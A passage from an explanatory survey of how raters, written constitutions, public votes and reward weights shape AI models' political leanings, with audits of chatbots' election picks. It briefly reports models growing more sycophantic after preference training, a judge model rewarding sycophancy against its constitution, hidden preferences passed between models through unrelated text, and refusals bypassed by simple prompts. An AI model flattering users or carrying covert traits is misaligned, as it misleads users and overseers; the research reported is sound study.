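| PRISM's US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| All raters, weighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| All raters, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | – | – | 1.49 |

In direct comparisons, the panel's model beat the unweighted model 61.8% of the time and the US sample's model 57.6% of the time. The weighted model beat the unweighted one 52.0% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 50.6% to 53.4%. The order was the same at all three model sizes. Sana and colleagues also combined GPT-5.2's rankings in six ways, including the Borda and Copeland methods. The panel's model came first each time, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on the method of combining rankings. But all six methods used the same 15,000 rankings, so their results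 aren't independent evidence.

They attribute the gains to demographic representativeness, but the weighted model's result makes this hard to accept for the largest gain. Weighting gives the average of the panel objectives, so if representativeness is what matters, a representative panel and a weighted pool should have broadly similar effects. But the panel model led the unweighted model by 0.53 points, and the weighted model led it by 0.08. Something else about the panel probably accounts for most of its advantage.

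Luck is one possible explanation, because the researchers drew only one panel, and another draw from the same lottery might have scored better or worse. Their confidence intervals reflect uncertainty about the rankings but not the variation between panels.

The other is the amount of data. In the table, the models with the fewest comparisons score highest. All the trained models received 3,538 updates, which meant two passes through the full dataset and about 20 through the panel's. Because the smaller datasets had changed the models more, Sana and colleagues retrained the panel's model with 2,200 updates and the US sample's with 2,100 to match the size of the change in the others. The order stayed the same, which makes it less likely that the panel's model scored highest simply because it had moved further from its starting point. Even then, training made about 12 passes through the panel's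 data and only two through the full dataset. The study has no random panel of 145 raters with the same number of comparisons, which would separate the effect of representativeness from the effect of a small dataset.

The test of weighted against unweighted pools is cleaner because both contain the same 57,750 comparisons. But the weighted version also gives each rater a fixed total weight, however many comparisons they made, while the unweighted version gives more weight to people who rated more answers. That difference could explain some of the 2-point lead. Answer length is a less convincing explanation. GPT-5.2 preferred the longer of two answers 53.7% of the time, so the weighted model's answers would have to be longer in about 77% of cases to produce the whole lead.

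Sana and colleagues also report that the advantage of their panels grows with model size. The weighted pool's lead over the unweighted one rose from 0.038 to 0.045 and then 0.076, and the panel's lead over the US sample also rose. But the panel's lead over the unweighted pool rose from 0.49 to 0.56 and then fell to 0.53. The largest model also comes from a different Llama release, so size isn't the only difference.

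The conclusion is also limited because the study judged the models against principles from a US public and used raters selected to resemble a US public. Success therefore means that one US-like group's ratings moved a model closer to another group's stated principles. The models might rank differently against principles from a German or Nigerian public. The raters were also an imperfect match for the US public, since only 56 of the 145 panel members took part from the US and the quotas left out political views. A panel could have the right mix of ages and religions and still lean strongly to one side on the minimum wage. The study doesn't report how the models would answer a question on that issue.

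### Training on a group's most common opinion

An experiment that trains models on survey opinions gives better evidence about positions. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used Pew Research Center survey questions in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, along with the recorded answers of 13 US groups defined by party, gender, education, income or marital status. A language model turned each question into a conversational query and wrote replies that argued for each of the survey's options. In each training pair, the preferred reply argued for a group's most common answer and the rejected reply argued for another option. The party comparison used 28,170 pairs for each party. No person rated the replies, but the pairs have the same form as comparisons from raters.

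The researchers trained four open models on these pairs and tested them on questions outside the training data. In cases where the groups' most common answers differed, which are the most informative, the models favoured a given group's answer 29.1% of the time before training. After DPO, they favoured their own group's answer 40.6% of the time and another group's answer 28.0% of the time. Training them simply to imitate the preferred replies gave 37.7% and 30.3%. Naming the group in the prompt, without training, had almost no effect, at 30.2% and 28.2%. The gap between own-group and other-group answers was largest when the groups were defined by party.

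Preference training can therefore move a model's position on contested questions, including ones it hasn't seen. It didn't improve the match equally for all groups, even though the groups in each comparison had the same questions and the same number of pairs. Before training, the models matched Democrats' answers better than Republicans'. Training improved the match for both, but more for Democrats, and the gap roughly doubled. The models also matched men's answers better than women's at first, but the gain for women was about three times as large, and the trained models matched women better. Gaps by education and income widened too, though the researchers could not rule out chance for those. A developer who collects the same amount of data from each group can therefore end up with a model that fits some groups much better than others.

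These training sets exaggerate how far apart the groups are because, like majority labels, they ignore the size of a majority. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) uses a related set of Pew questions and selects 100 on which most Democrats and most Republicans fall on opposite sides of the scale. On many of these questions, the two parties' full distributions of answers look similar. If 52% of one party and 48% of the other support a rise in the minimum wage, the parties differ by 4 percentage points, but the preferred replies in the two training sets are opposites. Zhao and colleagues say that they measure only a model's top choice and do not claim to reproduce the spread of opinion within a group.

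Their study mainly tested whether training on what a group likes to hear has the side effect of making a model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of the truth. It could do so because the model might learn to please an audience in general. The researchers measured sycophancy in seven ways. Three measures used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where the community had decided that the poster was in the wrong, then recorded how strongly a model reassured the poster, how fully it accepted the poster's version of events and how much it hedged. The other four used factual questions and measured, for example, how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user said "I don't think that's right."

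The shifts varied by group and by measure and went in both directions, so averaging hides much of the movement. A model could become less flattering in style while giving way more often on substance. DPO matched the group's opinions better than imitation did and produced smaller shifts in the harmful directions, so those harmful shifts aren't simply caused by fitting the group more closely. The test questions contained no clues about the user's group, and the trained models' prompts didn't describe one, so the models weren't just adapting to the user they were answering.

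### Traits that pass through unrelated data

If training a model on opinions changes its behaviour outside the training topic, training it on harmless material might also change its opinions. Raters' culture or politics may influence how they compare recipes or travel tips, and a model might learn more from that influence than anyone intended.

A model can pick up a preference from another model's text, even when the text has nothing to do with that preference. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), researchers told a teacher model to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase sentences unrelated to animals. They trained a second model on the paraphrases, then asked it 50 questions about its favourite animal, 200 times each. Compared with a model trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases, it named its teacher's favourite animal more often, by 19.1 percentage points for dolphins,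 11.1 for eagles, 2.6 for elephants and 2.1 for wolves. The 3.6-point effect for owls was not statistically significant. The size of the effect varied a lot from one animal to the next, for no obvious reason.

That model learned by imitating text, whereas raters influence a model only through their choices. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is closer to rating because a judge's scores pass the trait to the trained model. It tests both arbitrary preferences and manners, such as rudeness versus politeness. In the tests of manners, however, the judge is a copy of the model being trained, with an added instruction to value one trait. Human raters are not copies of the model they rate, and they rarely favor a single trait so strongly.

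Ali and colleagues ran a limited check with real people, testing whether group differences in ratings of one quality carried over to a closely related quality in the trained models. Models trained on women's and men's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness (p = 0.86). Models trained on emotional-awareness ratings did not differ significantly in toxicity between liberal and conservative raters (p = 0.50) or between White and Black raters (p = 0.88). The samples were small enough that the tests could have missed a weak effect, but the results do not support the idea that raters' traits spread easily through a model.

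In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) tested whether training a model to favour certain sports teams would change its political answers. Terry trained two copies of an open model with 32 billion parameters to name a favourite team, one on 98 examples with teams from coastal US states and the other on 99 examples with teams from the South. Americans associate the coasts with liberal politics and the South with conservative politics, so Terry predicted that the two copies would drift in those directions. He listed nine political questions in advance and asked for answers on a scale from 0 to 9.

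The prediction failed. Both copies moved away from the original model in much the same way, and neither leaned clearly left or right. Both became more supportive of gun rights and of abortion, for example. The main change was that the copies' answers varied more. The original model gave the same number at least 95% of the time on eight of the nine questions, while the trained copies sometimes gave extreme answers. Both occasionally rated their support for gay marriage at 1, where the original almost always gave 9.

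Terry offers two explanations unrelated to regional politics. The first is that the original model usually denies having opinions, and a hundred examples of stating a firm favourite may have taught the copies to express opinions of any kind. The second is that the training may have damaged the copies. When Terry asked them to explain their extreme answers, some contradicted themselves, and one justified its full support for abortion with "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". The copies had learned by imitating fixed answers rather than from ratings.

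The design is still a useful template for research on raters because it includes two opposite training sets. If Terry had trained only the Southern copy, its new support for gun rights would have looked like evidence that a preference for Southern teams brings Southern politics with it, but the coastal copy shows that it was not.

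## Experiments that set public input against a developer's own rules

A developer can write rules for how a model should behave and train it on judgments made under those rules. It can also ask the public to write or correct the rules. In a few studies, researchers have done this and compared the result with the developer's own text. In all of these studies, somebody still has to decide what a rule means for a particular answer, which gives them some of the rule writers' power.

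### How a written rule trains a model

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, trains a model on a list of principles in two stages. In the first, the model drafts an answer, criticises it against a principle and rewrites it, and is then trained to imitate the rewritten answers. In the second, a language model reads a prompt, two answers and a principle worded as an instruction, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and picks one of the answers. These picks replace human raters' comparisons, and the rest of training works as in RLHF.

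In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) describe how they turn a general rule into an instruction for choosing between two answers. They first rewrite "The AI should always avoid sharing personal user data" as a standard statement about what the assistant should not disclose, then as an instruction to choose the response that discloses no personal information. Their judge was a small open model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They treated the answer to which it gave the higher probability as its choice, and randomised the order of the two answers because such judges often favour an answer for its position.

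*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the judge model draws one principle from the constitution at random for each judgment. The principles therefore work like a pool of raters. Suppose a constitution has ten principles and the judge applies each of them correctly. On the minimum-wage question, a both-sides answer is better than a plain "yes" under six of them and worse under four. The labels then split 60–40, as they would with ten raters divided the same way, and in the ideal case the fitted rewards follow the Borda count with principles in place of people.

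Repeating a principle therefore gives it extra votes. If the developer restates one of the four outvoted principles three more times in slightly different words, the plain "yes" wins by seven principles to six. This is a realistic concern, because the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023 uses the word "harmless" six times, as *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) points out.

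OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, first published in 2024. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as a mix of background values and explicit rules, which the company uses in training, evaluation and governance. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* announced a major revision that stressed users' freedom to explore and debate ideas "without arbitrary restrictions". According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, that version gives OpenAI's platform rules the most authority, followed by instructions from developers who build on the model, then users' instructions, then default guidelines. One of the platform rules forbids helping with the targeted manipulation of political views.

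The Spec also says the model "should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum". Under these two rules, a user can get a speech for or against a higher minimum wage, but presumably not a thousand letters that each play on a particular voter's fears. The rules don't settle how the model should answer someone who asks whether the wage should rise. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) acknowledges that readers could interpret the opinion-spectrum line in many ways and so rank the same answers differently.

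Anthropic's current constitution, dated January 2026, is much more detailed than a list of instructions. About 60% of the criteria that Gaebler and colleagues drew from it fell under avoiding harm and being helpful. The others included honesty, human oversight, moral judgment and how Claude should balance its instructions. Even with this detail, a developer who wants to train on those criteria has to decide how much each one counts.

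### Who decides when principles conflict

Buyl and colleagues call this latitude alignment discretion. Given a pair of answers and a list of principles, the judge has nothing to decide if at least one principle favours one answer and none favours the other, which they call consensus. The judge does have to decide if two principles favour different answers (conflict) or if no principle favours either (indifference).

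To see how often each case occurs, the researchers used two public sets of human comparisons about safety: the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF and Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF. Neither came with a full list of principles, so the researchers borrowed 21 short ones, including "be helpful", "reject cruelty" and "protect free speech". OpenAI's GPT-4o then judged every pair of answers under each principle separately. The principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs.

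Even when the principles agreed, the human labels went against them in 28.9% of pairs in the Anthropic data and 14.4% in the Peking data. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too harsh. The raters had never seen the 21 principles, and Anthropic had largely let them use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. GPT-4o's reading of the principles is also open to dispute. Two other strong models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, went against the supposed consensus in 9.3% and 15.6% of the Anthropic pairs, so some of the raters' apparent arbitrariness probably comes from how GPT-4o interpreted the principles.

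When two principles conflicted, the researchers counted how often a judge's choice matched each one. They then scored each principle's priority with the logistic formula that RLHF uses for answers. No principle matched the judge's choice in every conflict. In the Anthropic data, raters gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Helpfulness, obedience and free speech came near the bottom, as one might expect in data about avoiding harm.

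Other judges ranked the principles differently from the human raters. The table shows the share of pairs that each judge put in the opposite order. Two unrelated rankings would differ on about 50% of pairs.

| Judge | Anthropic data | Peking data |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on the ratings (Llama 3) | 14% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53% | 16% |
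| Llama 3 after RLHF | 71% | 52% |

The reward model picked up the raters' priorities fairly well, but a language model trained with such a reward model did not. The trained Llama's ranking was no closer to the raters' than before training, when the difference in the Anthropic data was 69%. Buyl and colleagues suggest that RLHF may fail to pass on human priorities. That goes further than the test supports, because RLHF trains a model to write answers, and the researchers asked it to choose between two. The Llama model also went against the principles' consensus in about two thirds of the Anthropic pairs, which is worse than chance, so it may simply have been bad at choosing.

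Razeghi (2026) generalizes this objection in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*. A model writing its own reply can ask what the user means, hedge or refuse, and a test on fixed pairs of answers measures none of these choices. Razeghi bounds the possible error in the test's failure rate by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the test set give to any group of answers. If 30% of a model's own replies to political questions are refusals and the test set contains no refusals, that distance is at least 0.3, so the failure rate could be wrong by 30 percentage points or more.

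Razeghi also argues that a principle can be perfectly clear and still not determine how it should be applied. Two judges rating answers about the minimum wage could both say they were following the rule "be unbiased" and still choose differently. One might reward the answer that gives both sides equal space, while the other might reward the answer that reports the employment research most faithfully, even if that research helps one side.

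### A constitution by public vote

Huang and colleagues, from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, asked the public to write a constitution and trained a model on it. They recruited 1,002 US adults who were representative by age, gender, income and region, though not by race, which their survey company didn't track. They excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because such people had struggled with the task in a pilot.

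The participants used Polis, an online system in which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add statements for others to vote on. The researchers supplied 21 example statements to start, which Buyl and colleagues later used as their principles. Each person had to cast at least 30 votes before adding a statement. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

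Moderation then reduced the pool to 275 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and hateful statements, along with requests that no constitution could satisfy, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". They rewrote statements where they could. Most submissions therefore never reached the final selection, though many were probably repeats.

To choose among the remaining statements, the researchers didn't simply take the most popular ones. Polis placed participants on a two-dimensional map according to their votes and sorted them into clusters, which produced two opinion groups of 708 and 386 people. Each statement s received a score for group-aware consensus:

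GAC(s) = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

A statement scores well only if both groups tend to agree with it. The table compares this score with two alternatives, using three invented statements and two groups that make up 65% and 35% of participants.

| Agreement in A and B | Agreement overall | Group-aware consensus | Agreement in the less favourable group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 50% | 79% | 0.48 | 50% |
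| 86% and 86% | 86% | 0.74 | 86% |
| 78% and 98% | 85% | 0.76 | 78% |

The cutoff was 0.723, so the first statement would be left out even though nearly four fifths of participants supported it. The other two would be included, although the product and the simple percentage rank them differently. The researchers set the cutoff by taking top-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number they had counted in Anthropic's constitution. They acknowledge that this choice had no true reference point.

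The formula protects a minority only if its votes put it in a separate cluster. Suppose a religious minority makes up 5% of each of two clusters and unanimously rejects a statement that everyone else accepts. The statement scores 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and is easily included. The score also depends on how many clusters the software finds. With 90% agreement in every cluster, a statement scores 0.81 if there are two clusters and 0.59 if there are five.

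Finally, the researchers merged similar statements so that no idea would count more than once, and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Because each merged principle appears once, a principle that barely passed the cutoff has about as much influence in training as one that almost everyone supported. Huang and colleagues mention weighting principles by consensus as an alternative, but didn't try it.

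The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, including for people with disabilities. More than half of its principles encouraged good behaviour, whereas Anthropic's text focused on discouraging bad behaviour. Anthropic also drew on sources such as the UN Universal Declaration of Human Rights, while the public's statements seemed to be mostly original.

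### How the public's model differed

The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the random seeds and the human ratings of helpfulness that both models learned from. This isolates the effect of the constitution, but it means the public had a say in only part of the training.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
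| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo score | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo score | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

An Elo score summarises how often people prefer one model to another, and a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues describe the difference in harmlessness as only just significant. (Their table labels that row "harmfulness", but their text calls it harmlessness.) On these measures, the public's rules made the model little or no worse.

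The public model did better in all nine categories of a test of social bias, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. The test uses questions that don't give enough information to answer them, and checks whether the model falls back on a stereotype. A model trained to be impartial may be more likely to answer that it can't tell, which would lower its bias score without any deeper change.

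Public input hardly changed the model's political leaning. The researchers compared the models' answers to US opinion survey questions with those of groups from very conservative to very liberal. The public model matched every group 2 to 3 percentage points less well than the other model did, but leaned no further toward either end. Huang and colleagues think it matched less well because it more often declined to give an opinion, presumably because of the principles about impartiality.

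The model trained on public input was more willing than the one trained on Anthropic's constitution to answer controversial questions that evidence can settle. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why scientists believe the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. If asked about raising the minimum wage, a model like this might report the evidence on jobs but decline to say whether the increase is worth it. The researchers' comparisons are only illustrations, because they wrote the prompts to bring out differences between the two models.

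The selection method helps explain why public input didn't shift the model left or right. A principle that favoured one political side would probably have lost too much support in one of the opinion groups to reach the 0.723 cutoff. The remaining principles were ones nearly everyone could accept, such as being as "unbiased and objective as possible". The voting rule therefore favoured neutrality even before training began.

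It is less clear whether people like that position in practice, since PRISM participants gave lower scores to answers with a disclaimer that the model has no opinions. People may want impartiality in general and still be annoyed when an answer doesn't take a side. Votes on principles and ratings of answers can lead to different models even if the same people provide both.

Huang and colleagues didn't directly measure whether either model followed its constitution, and later work suggests this is a serious gap. Kyrychenko and colleagues took 185 principles, 40 of them from the most and least popular statements in the Polis vote, and had a model apply each one to 1,800 conversations that people had already rated. The model's choices matched people's more closely when a principle was worded positively, such as "Choose the response that is most reliable", than when it was worded negatively, such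 as choosing the "least unreliable". After training, however, the models followed the negatively worded principles better. Since the public constitution was more positive in tone than Anthropic's, some of the differences between the two models may come from its wording rather than from what the public wanted.

The same study found that a model trained on 15 of the 58 principles in an existing constitution still did well on safety tests. That fits the idea that long constitutions contain redundant principles. Removing a principle the public voted for might therefore change very little, at least in the behaviour that safety tests measure.

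### Agreeing on goals and leaving the rules to experts

In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) asked the public only about goals and had experts write the rules. They explain why with the example of Alice, a member of the public who rates chatbot answers to a person in a health crisis. She wants the answer that gives the person the best chance of survival, but without medical training she may pick the wrong one. Her rating combines a goal, which is hers to choose, with a prediction about which answer will achieve it.

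They tried this for conversations about mental health. About 300 people, from a sample meant to represent the US public, discussed what such conversations should achieve. GPT-4 drafted objectives from the statements with the broadest support, and seven mental health experts refined them. Another 300 or so people then voted on the objectives. To pass, an objective needed more than 75% support overall and more than 66% in every segment of the population, such as each age group, ethnicity, religion and political party. Support for the final sets was 96–98% overall and at least 92% in every segment.

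This "max-min" standard corresponds to the last column of the table of invented statements. It protects minorities that the researchers named in advance, while group-aware consensus protects those that emerge from the votes. Neither standard protects a small group that the researchers didn't name and whose votes don't form a cluster.

The experts wrote between 9 and 27 rules for each kind of conversation. For every rule and objective, the researchers took the share of experts who thought the rule would help and subtracted the share who thought it would hurt. The average was 0.35 on a scale from −1 to 1. That score could come from, for example, half the experts expecting a rule to help with an objective, 15% expecting it to hurt and the rest expecting no effect. The experts agreed less about the rules than the public had in its nearly unanimous vote.

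An automatic score based on the rules agreed closely with experts' assessments of 65 chatbot answers (r = 0.84). Konya and colleagues didn't train a model on the score, so the study shows how to measure agreement with public goals but not what kind of model such training would produce. They note that an earlier, similar process, in which the public voted on a full policy for mental health conversations, reached only 76% support. Their explanation is that people who disagree about what works can still want the same outcomes.

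This method is better suited to mental health than to politics. On the minimum wage, experts could predict the effects on pay and jobs, but someone would still have to weigh one popular goal against the other. If the experts do that when they write the rules, they are setting priorities as well as making predictions.

### Asking people to check the Model Spec

OpenAI's 2025 study started from the company's own rules, the Model Spec, and used the public to look for faults in them. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, around a third of them in the US. All of them could read English, but they never read the Spec. OpenAI chose prompts on which the best behaviour was debatable and showed participants four answers to each. It had generated three of the answers to reflect different realistic opinions on how to respond, and the fourth came from GPT-4o. Each participant ranked the answers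 to 5 to 20 prompts and explained the rankings.

OpenAI had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers by the Spec's rules. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is hard to interpret because, as OpenAI acknowledges, earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the ranking model interpreted the Spec. If the model simply favours answers that people like, it could agree with the participants whatever OpenAI meant by the Spec. Having the same model rank the answers without seeing the Spec would show how much of the agreement comes from the rules. The average also hides the disagreements that matter most for contested questions,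 since political content was one of the areas where participants and the model diverged.

The researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted new wording and kept the drafts that brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The second method caught subtler points, such as how to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, but was slower.

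OpenAI's internal reviewers made the final decisions, adopting some proposals, postponing others and rejecting the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, reports that the guidelines on political content were among those that changed. The more authority a rule had in the Spec, the less likely proposals to change it were to succeed, so the public had the least influence over platform rules such as the one on political manipulation.

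OpenAI was cautious because participants had judged individual answers. A person can reasonably like a persuasive message written for one voter and still object to a system that produces millions of them, but can't express that objection by ranking four answers. This is a fair point about the method, but it also lets OpenAI overrule the public on the questions where the two disagree most, based on considerations it never raised with the participants. OpenAI didn't show them the final proposals either.

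The study also focused on preferences that most participants shared and left disagreements for later research. Like group-aware consensus, this approach can identify rules that nearly everyone accepts, but it gives little guidance when the public is split 55–45.

### Changing two numbers

None of these projects moved a model noticeably to the left or right. The rubric experiment by Gaebler and colleagues did, by raising the weight on conservative argument and lowering the weight on liberal argument by the same amount, δ. An answer y with an original reward of R(y) then gets

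R_new(y) = R(y) + δ (C(y) − L(y))

C(y) and L(y) are the answer's scores for conservative and liberal argument. The answer's reward stays the same if it argues both sides equally well or argues neither.

Suppose three answers to the minimum-wage question start with rewards of 1.0 for a liberal answer, 0.8 for a balanced one and 0.5 for a conservative one, and each one-sided answer scores 1 for its own side and 0 for the other. The liberal answer has the highest reward when δ is below 0.2, the balanced answer when δ is between 0.2 and 0.3, and the conservative answer when δ is above 0.3. A developer who wants balance has to set δ within the middle range, because the liberal answer has the highest reward if the weights are left unchanged.

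On questions from 25 US political topics, changing δ moved the three trained models across a range about as wide as that of a collection of existing open and commercial models. Two of the three reached or passed both ends of the existing models' range. Two numbers were therefore enough to reproduce most of the variation among models from different companies.

Raising the reward for fulfilling requests, which was separate from the two political weights, also made some models more liberal, especially Google's Gemma when its conservative weighting was strong. A developer could therefore shift a model's politics unintentionally by deciding how cautious it should be.

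The same experiment gives a clear example of discretion. Before changing any weights, Gaebler and colleagues had each of their three models rank answers under Claude's constitution and fitted the weights that best explained the rankings. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, close to zero for Alibaba's Qwen and negative for OpenAI's open model. All three models were given the same text, and only OpenAI's clearly applied that part as written. Because the weight was visible, the researchers could correct it, which would have been much harder with an ordinary reward model.

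Gaebler and colleagues stress that their method doesn't settle which priorities a model should have. A company could choose the weights itself or let the public vote on them, for instance by asking each member of a representative panel for a preferred value of δ and using the median. Nobody in these studies has tried that.

### Who should have the final say

Huang and colleagues argue for public input on the grounds of fair procedure. They follow the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that the task is to find principles people widely regard as fair, not to discover the true moral theory and program it into a machine. People who lose a vote may still accept the result if everyone had an equal chance to speak and vote. A few employees of one company can't give the public that chance by writing the rules themselves, however careful they are. A wider group may also notice what the employees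 overlooked, as the public constitution's attention to disability suggests.

A critic can reply that these projects claim public authority without giving the public much power. Company researchers chose the participants, the example statements, the prompts and the cutoff, and at OpenAI they also chose which proposals to accept. OpenAI itself worries that automating so much of the process could make it less legitimate. About a thousand US adults also can't speak for users in other countries. Drawing panels by lottery, as in the study by Sana and colleagues, solves only part of this problem, because someone still has to choose which population to draw from.

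Another objection is that some principles shouldn't depend on a vote. Drawing on legal theory, Buyl and colleagues argue that fundamental rights should take priority over operational guidelines, and they criticise judges that ranked free expression below "be helpful". Their data came from conversations about harm, where free speech often means tolerating an offensive answer, so the ranking may be weak evidence about political debate. But the objection applies to any process that selects rules by popularity, even one that requires the support of every large group.

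One argument for a developer's own rules is consistency. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares a model to a judge who has to apply general rules to unforeseen cases. A judge relies on precedent and, when precedent allows several outcomes, on values such as justice, then gives reasons that guide later judges. A single author can at least try to make the rules fit together in this way. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, added principles to the public constitution one at a time, which they acknowledge left the model to decide what to do when two of them conflicted.

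Expertise is another advantage, as the example of Alice shows, and so is accountability. When a company publishes its rules, outsiders can criticise them and point out when a model breaks them. It is much harder to hold forty anonymous contractors responsible for the average of their ratings.

Courts, however, have safeguards that AI companies lack. Buyl and colleagues point out that legal precedents develop slowly, case by case, which gives others time to review and correct them, while a model can repeat one way of resolving a conflict in millions of conversations as soon as it is released. They warn of "alignment-washing", in which attractive principles give a false impression of how a system behaves. Gemma's reward for sycophancy under a constitution that discourages it shows how this could happen unintentionally.

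Razeghi proposes recording why one principle prevailed over another, much as a court publishes its reasoning. Gaebler and colleagues' weights are a more compact record. A company could publish them alongside its principles, whether the public or its own staff wrote those principles. Outsiders could then see how much liberal and conservative arguments each counted. They would still have to test the model, because the weights depend on how accurately a judge scores each answer, and training can exploit any behaviour the rubric leaves out.

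## Audits of released models: where they stand and how that is measured

Different audits in 2026 found much the same group of released models to be left-leaning, centrist or almost wholly partisan. The auditors asked the models for different things, such as a candidate's name, a 30-word answer, an essay or a long conversation. They also had different ideas of what counts as a central answer.

### Forced choices

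A forced-choice test makes a model pick one option. Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell University professor Tapan Parikh, ran one before the US midterm elections of November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*, the studio asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races for Congress and governor. It instructed them to give one name and not to "hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding". OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97% of its answers, and Elon Musk's Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92%. The two models picked the same candidate in fewer than 10% of races.

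These percentages show which side a model favours but not by how much. Suppose the Democrat stands at −0.5 on a left–right scale and the Republican at 0.5, and a model always picks the nearer candidate. Models at −0.05 and −0.9 would then both choose the Democrat every time. Majority labels lose the size of a majority in a similar way. An even split is also hard to interpret, because the model might be moderate or might be choosing at random.

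Grok's lean seems to have come mostly from the web. When Parikh repeated 30 of the races without internet search, Grok refused to choose in 27 and named the Democrat in the other three. GPT still named the Democrat in 24, a Republican in one and nobody in five. With search on, Grok cited X in 41% of its answers and a Christian conservative voter guide in 39%. It searched more for immigration, taxes and crime, while GPT searched more for healthcare and abortion. UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats* adds that every request to Grok carried about 1,240 tokens (short pieces of text) that the researchers could neither see nor remove, so hidden instructions may have affected the searches.

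The consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok declined to answer the same question. OpenAI argued that the test therefore didn't reflect what its users experience. Parikh said that simple prompts could bypass the refusals and that the recommendations were then largely the same.

Users can also get help with a choice by supplying their own criteria. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a West Virginia voter who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. It declined to tell him how to vote but offered to compare candidates "according to criteria you choose".

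Miyazaki and Hall measured how much such criteria matter in Japan's election of February 2026. They had five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI recommend one of eleven parties to invented voters, and collected 36,300 observations. Changing a voter's policy views moved the recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while changing demographic details moved them by 0.5 to 7 points, according to APARC, a research centre at Stanford. Under this design, a good model matches voters to parties accurately, whatever position it would take by itself.

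Political quizzes force respondents to choose a degree of agreement with each statement. The best known, the Political Compass Test, turns reactions to 62 statements into a social and an economic score, each from −10 to 10. The quiz's designers decided where zero, the center, falls. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, collected almost 2,700 results from four small open models and their retrained versions. Rewording the prompt strongly affected the economic scores. Further training also shifted the scores, about as often with nonpolitical text as with political text. Reading mathematical formulas doesn't change a person's politics, so the scores may not measure anything like a person's ideology.

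*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) supplements quizzes with three other methods: comparing the models' language with that of Democrats and Republicans in Congress, examining their policy recommendations, and measuring how positively they write about political figures. All four methods showed a left lean in most of the chatbots. The design of the quizzes is therefore unlikely to explain the direction of the lean, though it could still distort the measured size.

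### Short answers

In June 2026, the Washington Post asked six models 30 political questions and limited each answer to 30 words. A reporter marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both, and answers that gave both sides counted as central (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* lists the full results.

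| Model | Only left | Only right | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% |

Arya comes from a right-wing social network that advertises its "conservative principles", but many of Arya's answers evidently didn't reflect them. In the first column, the gap between Claude and Grok is one answer out of 30.

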